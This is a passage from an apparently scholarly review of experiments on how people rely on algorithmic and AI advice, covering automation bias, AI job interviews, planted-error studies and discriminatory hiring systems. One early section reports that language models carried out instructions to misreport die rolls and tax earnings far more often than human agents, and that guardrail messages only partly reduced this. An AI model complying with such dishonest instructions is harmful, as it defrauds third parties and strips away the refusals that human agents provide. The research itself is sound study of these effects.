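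Replays and simulated cases fix the machine's task in advance. Outside the laboratory, people set the task, and they may ask a machine to do things they would not do themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on the instructions people give machines and what the machines do in response.

Most of these tests used die rolls. Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six paid six cents whatever the actual roll. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

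| Who reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program following the participant's rule for each number | About 75% |
| A program trained on example reports that the participant chose | About 50% |
| A program that the participant set on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, about half of those who could choose whether to delegate did so, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

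Köbis and colleagues attribute the decline to vagueness. Participants who write rules have to spell out the lie, such as reporting a six after a roll of two, while those who turn a dial towards profit can get false reports without specifying them. Telling software to minimise unpaid rent is more like turning the dial than writing a rule, because nobody at the housing office has to spell out what should happen to a family that falls behind.

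The 15% probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because only the setting at one end of the seven-setting dial counted as honest. A participant who avoided extremes or was unsure what the middle settings did counted as a partial cheat. In the table's first row, people only had to copy what they saw to count as honest. The main findings still held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead of these categories.

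Later experiments used language models, and 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. By their own account, they requested some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they did not request reliably more of it from machines than from humans. Vague instructions therefore seem to matter more than whether the agent is a machine.

When told to cheat on every roll, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. About half of the human agents refused and reported honestly, even though the researchers paid them to follow the instructions. To check whether people had simply written more persuasive instructions for machines, the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other. The machines still complied, and many of the human agents still refused.

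The pattern was similar when the task was to report earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, while machines carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. People also asked for slightly more cheating from machines in the tax task. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for a human agent.

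If a manager tells benefits officers to reject every tenth claim to save money, some of them will refuse or complain. Comparisons of human-alone and algorithm-alone decisions rarely take account of such refusals. Running past claims through the software would not show that replacing the officers removes this safeguard, because the software is tested with proper instructions.

Warnings reduced cheating more in some models than in others. The researchers added one of three messages: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or an outright ban on misreporting. They placed it either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the participant's request. In the die task, any of these messages made GPT-4 refuse most of the time. The other three models mostly continued to cheat unless the outright ban came at the end of the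 request. An agency would find that remedy hard to apply because it would have to foresee and ban each kind of misconduct.

GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and the other three models came out between May and December 2024. The oldest model was the easiest to restrain, so compliance does not necessarily decline as models improve. The percentages should not be applied to the models that companies sell in 2026. The setting was also artificial, because American volunteers played online for a few cents and had no employer or auditor to answer to. After both doing the task and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future.

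People may not much mind when the person they are dealing with delegates to an algorithm. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants dealt with a language model that had taken over from another person. They behaved about as generously when that person had chosen to delegate (0.53 on an index of prosocial behaviour) as when the model had been assigned by chance (0.55). When people could delegate without telling the other side, they often did, but this did not lower the payoffs.

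### An AI interviewer and a human recruiter

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI voice agent that interviews job applicants by itself and then passes the results to someone else. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with the AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

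The voice agent interviews applicants autonomously. It discloses at the start of the call that it is an AI, then follows the company's interview guide and chooses follow-up questions without a recruiter's approval. For the recruiter, the agent is a decision-support tool. The recruiter reads the transcript, listens to the recording, reviews the applicant's results on a language and reasoning test, and decides whether to make an offer. The agent makes no recommendation for the recruiter to override, but the recruiter can still give the interview less weight.

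The company assigned 13,557 applications to a human interviewer and 40,103 to the AI. The table shows Jabarian and Henkel's counts as rates per 10,000 applications.

| Per 10,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 870 | 973 |
| Started the job | 563 | 662 |
| Still employed after a month | 462 | 542 |

With AI interviews, offers rose by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month employment by 17%, and none of these differences is plausibly due to chance. In a survey after the experiment, only 15% of the company's recruiters predicted more offers after AI interviews, while 36% predicted fewer.

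The recruiters might have made more offers because they lowered their standards. The selective labels problem applies here too, since nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done in the job. After human interviews, about 53% of offers led to at least a month's employment, so if the recruiters had just let in weaker applicants, no more than about 55 of the 103 extra offers should have done so. Instead, 80 more people were still employed after a month. This suggests that the new process did more than let additional people through, although both increases have sizeable margins of error (standard errors of about 28 for the offers and 21 for the employees).

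Jabarian and Henkel think that the AI collected more useful information. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five in recruiters' interviews, and contained more of the kind of conversation that tended to precede offers when recruiters did the interviewing. In the 2026 version of the paper, they emphasise the AI's consistency. They argue that recruiters vary in how they conduct interviews, and that a system that asks everyone about the same things removes some of that variation while still adapting to the applicant. This resembles the explanation for why the "predicted judge" in New York succeeded.

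Speed may also have contributed. The AI could interview applicants at a time that suited them, often much sooner than a recruiter could. Applicants in this market often apply to several recruitment companies at once, so some of the extra employees may be people the company would otherwise have lost to a competitor.

*Better Together* (2025) describes a design that separates the effect of the information in an AI interview from the effect of which applicants complete it. The researchers invited 4,323 applicants to an interview, and 1,108 completed it. They then varied only whether recruiters saw the resulting report. Because the applicants were the same either way, any difference in the recruiters' choices had to come from the information. This separation matters because most applicants did not complete the interview, and those who finish a 30-to-40-minute interview may want the job more.

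Applicants seemed fairly comfortable with the AI. Of those who could choose, 78% picked it, although they had somewhat lower test scores than those who picked a recruiter. In a survey that 14% of those invited completed, applicants found the AI less natural, but fewer reported gender discrimination (3.3%, compared with 6.0% after human interviews). About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical faults disrupted another 7%. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, which would reduce any savings.

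It is unclear how far the results apply elsewhere. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, points out that they come from a single provider, labour market and type of job. A month's employment is also a modest measure of success, although the 2026 version of the paper reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Jabarian and Henkel do not name the language model behind the voice agent, so readers cannot compare it with current models. PSG had no part in the analysis, but Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the experiment.

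The recruiters scored the AI's interviews slightly higher than their own, at an average of 2.01 compared with 1.90 on a three-point scale, but relied on those scores less. Among applicants who came in person, an interview score one standard deviation higher went with an increase in the chance of an offer of 9.1 percentage points after a human interview, but only 4.4 points after an AI interview. The language test mattered more after an AI interview, at 13.6 points compared with 10.8 after a human one. When Jabarian and Henkel included remote applicants, the recruiters still gave less weight to the AI's interviews, but the extra weight on the language test was small enough to be due to chance.

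Recruiters could have given the AI's interviews less weight because they distrusted the AI or because they had taken no part in the conversations. They had conducted every human interview they reviewed, and they might have been just as wary of a colleague's interview. A further group, in which recruiters reviewed each other's interviews, would have separated the two explanations. Even then, giving the AI's interviews less weight would count as algorithm aversion only if they deserved more than they got, and a researcher would have to know which interviews were misleading to establish that.

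## Experiments that plant errors in the advice

In a typical experiment, researchers give people a series of cases with an algorithm's suggestions, make some of the suggestions deliberately wrong, and count how often people follow those. They need the errors because they can't detect over-reliance when all the advice is correct. A caseworker who checks every suggestion against the file and one who accepts them all unread will both agree with the tool whenever it is right, and their decisions will differ only when it is wrong.

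### Measures of reliance

Researchers separate automation bias into two kinds of error and count each one. A commission error is following wrong advice despite evidence against it, and an omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. People also miss problems without an aid, so researchers need a group without one to tell how many omissions the aid caused.

In many experiments, participants answer once before seeing the advice and again afterward. The switching rate is the share of cases in which a participant adopts the advice, counting only cases where the first answer differed from it. Researchers calculate the rate separately for right and wrong advice, since someone who uses advice well will often switch when it is right and rarely when it is wrong.

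Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates without planting any errors. They asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them the answer of a language model with the sources it cited, and let them revise. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of their 736 decisions, these are the ones in which either the physician or the model, but not both, was right at the start:

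| Before the advice | Decisions | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right | 171 | 110 adopted the model's answer (64%) |
| Physician right, model wrong | 48 | 17 gave up their own answer (35%) |

Physicians could have abandoned a right answer for wrong advice in only 48 of the 736 decisions, so the 35% figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 49%. Planting errors in the advice produces more such cases from the same number of participants.

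The rate of harmful changes also depends on the denominator. The 17 harmful changes are 35% of the cases in which one could occur but only 2% of all decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, reports an automation bias rate of 7%, which is 38 harmful changes out of all 560 assessments made with AI support. The experts made 29 changes for the better, so on this count the advice did slightly more harm than good, even though 7% sounds low.

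A single rate can mislead even with the right denominator. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was wrong in a quarter of the trials. Participants with the richest display followed right advice more often than those with the plainest (77.4% compared with 67.8%), but they also overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% compared with 43.8%). Taken alone, the first difference would look like better judgement. The second was too small to rule out chance, but nothing suggests that the richer display helped people tell good advice from bad, and they may just have followed more advice overall.

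If nobody records a first answer, researchers can estimate switching from a control group, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does for some of its data. They divide the increase in agreement by the rate of disagreement without the advice. In Dane County, the advice raised agreement from 69.9% to 75.5%, which is 5.6 of a possible 30.1 percentage points, or a net switching rate of about 19%. This rate measures how far the judge moved toward the advice, but not whether the judge moved in the right cases.

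Asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice may make them rely on it less. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. A judge who finds a risk score at the front of the file also sees the advice first, so experiments that collect a first answer could understate how much judges rely on the scores.

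When the answer is a number, researchers can measure partial movement with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a caseworker thinks a disabled man needs 10 hours of home help a week. An algorithm suggests 18 hours, and she settles on 12. The weight she gave the advice is (12 − 10) / (18 − 10) = 0.25, because she moved a quarter of the way towards it. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The measure is undefined if her first estimate equals the advice, and it becomes erratic if the two are close. If the algorithm had suggested 11 hours and she had settled on 13, the weight would be 3.

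Whether 0.25 is too low depends on how accurate the two estimates are. If their errors are independent and neither is systematically too high or too low, the most accurate mixture gives the advice a weight of

(caseworker's error)² / [(caseworker's error)² + (algorithm's error)²]

where each error is a standard deviation, a measure of its typical size. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If her typical error is twice the algorithm's, it is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and a weight of 0.25 would be clear algorithm aversion. If the algorithm's error is twice hers, the best weight is 0.2, and she has relied on it slightly too much.

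### The flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the classic experiment on automation bias, compared people who had a computer aid in a simulated cockpit with people who did the same task without one. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes it as the first study to make that comparison directly.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, gives the details. The 80 participants, all students, used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. They faced 100 such events over eight flights of about eight minutes each. For half of the students, a computer announced the events and what to press.

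The researchers made the computer give no message about six events and a wrong instruction on six others. They warned the students that the computer could fail in both ways and told them the gauges and map were always right. The screen therefore showed the evidence needed to catch every error.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
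| 6 events on which it stayed silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is what remains of the unaided group's total; these students had no instruction to mislead them.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. One student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Overconfidence in the aid does not explain this well, because the students thought on average that it was about 81% reliable, below the true figure of 94%.

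Over the whole task, students with the aid succeeded on 5 more events in 100 than students without it. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, participants without automation outperformed the others, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The overall result depends on how often the aid fails. On these figures, the aid raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points when it worked and lowered it by about 51 points, averaged over the two kinds of failure, when it did not. If it had failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%, and the students had treated it in the same way, the two groups would have performed equally well.

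In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka and her colleagues tested whether working in pairs, adding the word "Verify" to the computer's instructions, or changing the training would reduce errors. Neither working in pairs nor the prompt made a measurable difference to either kind of error. Students who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Merely telling students that they must check every instruction did not reliably help. No remedy reduced omission errors, perhaps because a missing alert gives people nothing specific to check.

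Professional pilots also acted on wrong advice. Aviation Today reports on simulated flights in which the alerting system falsely indicated an engine fire, and almost all the pilots shut down an engine. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire, and in a questionnaire afterwards the pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose one.

### Physicians with wrong advice from ChatGPT

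*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* applies the design to a language model. In this randomised trial, run from June to August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half received ChatGPT-4o's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

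Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

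These averages include three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the altered cases was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. But physicians who spotted an error may have become suspicious of good advice too, in which case some of the difference came from the unaltered cases.

Not all of the loss is automation bias, because the comparison group received correct advice rather than none. Suppose that physicians working alone would have scored 75% on the altered cases, compared with about 85% with correct advice and about 57% with wrong advice. Only 18 points of the loss would then come from physicians being misled, and the other 10 would come from their not having correct advice. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects, as the unaided students did in the flight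 simulator.

The mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists that the EDPS cites has the same limitation but shows a larger drop in accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the figures. The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

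*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors received advice written entirely by people, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. Doctors may therefore defer to advice in general, and "automation bias" may not be quite the right name for this. An agency that replaced its software with a human adviser would not necessarily solve the problem, although it might get fewer errors or different ones.

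A second trial of language-model advice tested a way to make physicians more careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 AI-trained physicians who received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

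The ratings came from three other language models, so the physicians in effect received a second opinion on which recommendations to doubt. This could be useful in a hospital, but it does not show that physicians became better at finding errors themselves. The other models may also catch an error a researcher inserted more easily than a natural one, because they could all make the same natural error.

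### How planted errors differ from real ones

The researchers made the advice wrong in 12% of events in the flight simulator, 30% of the main set of mammograms, and half of the cases in the physician trials. Working tools can be far more accurate. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), 120 of the 5,264 AI predictions that pathologists saw were wrong (2.3%). In 12 cases, a pathologist did worse by adopting a wrong prediction.

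An average score from an experiment therefore applies only to a tool that is wrong as often as the one tested. If wrong advice lowers the score by 28 points per case, as it may have in the first physician trial, a tool that is wrong in 2% of cases would lower the average by only about half a point compared with a perfect tool. But the effect of each error may not stay the same. People who see an error in every second case have good reason to become suspicious, while someone who has seen a hundred correct suggestions may stop checking. Over-reliance can also grow with use, and a 75-minute session would be too short to show this. Planted errors are thus likely to exaggerate the total harm from a tool that is rarely wrong, but they could understate how often people miss its mistakes.

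Real errors may also be more convincing than invented ones. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians sometimes had the right answer when the model did not. Those who thought that at least one of the model's citations supported the wrong answer gave up their own in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no support. The numbers are small, and some physicians may have judged the sources more favorably because the answer had already persuaded them. Even so, a researcher who inserts a wrong diagnosis without plausible evidence could find less over-reliance than the same physicians would show with a real system.

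Misdiagnosing an invented patient harms nobody and puts nobody's job at risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. Real stakes could make officials more careful, or make them follow the tool because it gives them an excuse if something goes wrong.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a program did little better than chance at distinguishing the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is some evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's output. The trial doesn't show how they would have responded to a wrong diagnosis, because the researchers did not plant one. Planting an error would hardly be ethical with real patients.

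Pilots and radiologists made the same kinds of error as students, so the basic finding depends less on the choice of participants than one might expect. The choice matters more for the size of the effect, which differed between experienced and inexperienced radiologists. The civil servants and recruiters who took part in other experiments more closely resemble the officials who use decision-support tools.

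### Pooled results from many experiments

Planted errors show what happens when advice is wrong, but whether people do better with an algorithm overall also depends on how much they gain when the advice is right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

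They combined results on different scales using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). They did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The second comparison varied a great deal with the task and with who was stronger:

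| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between that gain and the loss on decisions is unlikely to be due to chance.

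Two tasks from the same experiment illustrate the last two rows. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When they had to classify pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. People who are worse than the AI may override it when it is right.

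Dane County may be an exception to this pattern. The judge there was probably better than the formula, yet the trial detected no improvement from the advice. Its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest one. Even so, a pattern found across laboratory tasks may not hold in a particular court.

An agency that may not automate a decision, for legal or ethical reasons, needs to know whether its officials do better with the tool than without it. In the experiments, people did better with the tool on average. An agency that is free to choose any arrangement should instead compare the combination with either the officials alone or the tool alone, whichever does better. Many of the experiments measured simple accuracy, which amounts to setting ℓ, the weight of a false positive relative to a false negative, to 1. A combination that is less accurate than the tool alone might still be preferable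 if people catch the tool's rare but disastrous errors.

Studies probably exaggerate somewhat how much better people do with AI than alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals were more likely to publish experiments in which the AI helped. They found no such signs when people using AI were compared with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis of tools that explain their output, reports larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias.

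Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was older software that classifies or predicts. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Without the outlying experiments it is −0.20, close to the earlier result.

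AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the new analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different company agreed with 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include. Errors in individual entries are therefore likely, but they could reverse the overall result only if they skewed it in the same direction. The analysis excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so the 2024 figures are more relevant to points tables like the PSA.

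Narrower reviews also find that people do better with AI than alone. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) puts the gain in creative performance at g = 0.27, from 21 comparisons. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a pooled analysis in which clinicians with language models outperformed clinicians without them on several diagnostic measures, though the evidence had substantial risks of bias. It also describes three randomised trials of physicians with language models, none of which showed that physicians using a model were automatically better than the model alone.

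Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) challenged the 2024 analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined its 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. In the others, participants had to decide when to trust the AI without ever finding out when it had been wrong.

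With such feedback, people and AI together did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). Without it they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Explanations may help mainly when people can find out which ones to believe. However, none of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, and those that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

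This remedy would be hard to apply in courts. A judge who releases a defendant may learn only months later, if at all, that the defendant missed a hearing. The judge never learns that a cash bail order was needless, because no one can observe what the defendant would have done without it (the selective labels problem).

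## Experiments on unfair advice and shifted priorities

Counting how often people follow wrong advice works only when each case has a right answer. Many official decisions have none, and advice can do harm that a count of errors would miss. A hiring tool may disadvantage women even if it predicts performance well, and an accurate risk score may lead a judge to focus on risk and neglect other considerations. Researchers have studied these effects with simulated decisions about teachers' contracts, job and loan applications, and bail.

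### Which teacher to let go

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on a school board that could keep only two of three teachers hired for a trial period. Ordinary citizens do make such decisions, because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and the others that human consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate.

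The researchers made the scores and the written evaluations conflict. One teacher had a score of 4 and the others had 6 and 8, but the negative written evaluation always went to one of the higher-scoring teachers. A participant who dropped the teacher with the 4 had therefore followed the score against the written evidence. The researchers modelled the task on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithm's score despite her good record.

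| Participants who dropped the teacher with the lowest score | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in any of the three studies, meaning that people did not follow the algorithm more than they followed human experts. Comparing the two is a stricter test than the one in the flight simulator, because it separates deference to machines from deference to advice in general. Among the citizens, however, the data do not rule out an advantage for the algorithm of up to about 4 percentage points.

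The scores had little influence. About four in five citizens dropped the teacher with the negative evaluation. About 11% dropped the one with the lowest score, but 8% dropped the remaining teacher, who was worst on neither measure. Some of the 11% may therefore have been inattentive, but it is impossible to tell how many because there was no comparison group that saw no scores.

The students in the flight simulator, by contrast, followed most of the computer's wrong instructions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that people in aviation and healthcare are used to reliable automation, while few of their own participants knew much about algorithms in government. This explanation fits pilots better than it fits the students, who were new to their aid. The layout of the task may matter more, because the students had to look away from a moving target to check a gauge, whereas the school board members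 had the contrary evidence in the same table as the score.

### The same score with a Moroccan name

In the March 2020 study and the one with civil servants, the researchers also tested for selective adherence. They gave the lowest-scoring teacher the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, for about half of the participants and a typical Dutch surname for the rest. The analysis covers only participants of Dutch descent.

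| Participants who dropped the teacher with the lowest score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, score from an algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, score from human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, score from an algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, score from human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Overall, 12.3% of the citizens dropped the teacher when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc read this as selective adherence, but the evidence is weak. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which counts only effects in the predicted direction. Nearly all of the difference comes from participants who thought that human experts had produced the scores. Among those who thought that an algorithm had produced them, it was 1 percentage point. The contrast between the two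 groups could be due to chance, so the study does not show that algorithms protect people from their own prejudice, but it also gives little direct evidence that people follow algorithms selectively.

Another weakness of the design is that the researchers never gave the Moroccan name to a teacher with a higher score, so they can't rule out that some participants were more willing to drop El Amrani regardless of her score. That would be ordinary discrimination, which would have occurred even without advice.

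The civil servants did the opposite, dropping the teacher less often when she had the Moroccan name (5.0% compared with 8.3%). They took part a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and warier of algorithms. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who did not know that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

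This explanation is plausible, but the design cannot confirm it. The researchers tested citizens before the scandal and civil servants after it, so they cannot separate the effect of the scandal from that of being a civil servant. The civil servants were older and better educated than the citizens, fewer of them were women, and their training may have taught them to guard against prejudice. They also belonged to a survey panel run by a government-owned organisation, and may have wanted to appear fair. The figures for the 498 do not settle the matter, because this smaller group also followed the algorithm somewhat less than the experts, and the figures concern trust in algorithms, not the treatment of El Amrani. Testing civil servants again some years later would have helped, because the effect of a scandal should fade over time, unlike that of training.

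### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory system

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether professionals would resist a system that discriminated. They varied the advice, whereas the Dutch experiments varied the person it concerned.

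The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. To test work effort, they had each applicant do as many sums as possible in five minutes. Each applicant also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how good an employee or borrower each applicant had been.

They used these results to train two kinds of system to predict performance. The "fair" system used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" system also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

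In the main experiment, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from the fair system and 477 to receive advice from the generic one. The advice consisted of a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. Professionals earned money according to how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. The researchers told those who received advice which kind of system it came from, and warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

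The professionals followed the two systems at the same low rate. Even when the system graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion.

The advice nevertheless changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals without advice favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into a preference for men with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

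People can largely ignore a system and still discriminate as it does, because a small influence is enough if it always works in the same direction. Suppose that professionals without advice choose the woman in 53 of 100 pairs made up of a man and an equally qualified woman. If a system recommends the man every time, it has to change only six of those 53 decisions for the men to lead 53 to 47.

#### The professionals' own preferences

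Before the choices began, the researchers asked the professionals which types of applicant they preferred. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians to prefer Italians. These preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had the fair system, the generic system or no advice. This eases the worry that a prejudiced manager could use a fair system's unbiased grade as a baseline and then discriminate more precisely.

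The same result is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that professionals overrode the fair system to favour the applicants they preferred and followed the generic system more when it shared their preferences. A manager who prefers men will often agree with a system that prefers men, even if she never looks at its grades. Her adherence is selective only if her preferences change how much weight she gives the advice, and the equal effect of preferences in all three groups is no evidence of that.

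The professionals also had a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice. In the researchers' checks, the generic systems were right about 91% of the time and the fair ones about 85%, although the researchers did not test them on a separate set of applicants. Someone who understood the warning might still have followed the generic system to earn more. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish professionals who failed to notice the discrimination from those who noticed it but did not mind enough to give up money.

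The follow-up interviews suggest that not minding enough was at least part of the reason. Thirteen of the professionals volunteered to replay some of the choices while thinking aloud. They could distinguish their own biases from those of their employer and of society, but saw it as their job to represent the employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also thought they were better than a system at judging individual circumstances and qualities such as how someone comes across in an interview. They complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well, and asked for guidance on when to override the system. Thirteen volunteers may not be typical of the 1,411, but their answers help explain why a warning on the screen made so little difference.

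The researchers then held workshops with 14 specialists in fair AI and eight policymakers. Both groups wanted agencies to monitor the results of decisions made with AI instead of merely checking that the rules had been followed. The full project report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), also recommends letting officials record their reasons for an override and showing them data on their own biases. These proposals are sensible, but the experiment did not test them.

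### Unequal responses to the same risk score

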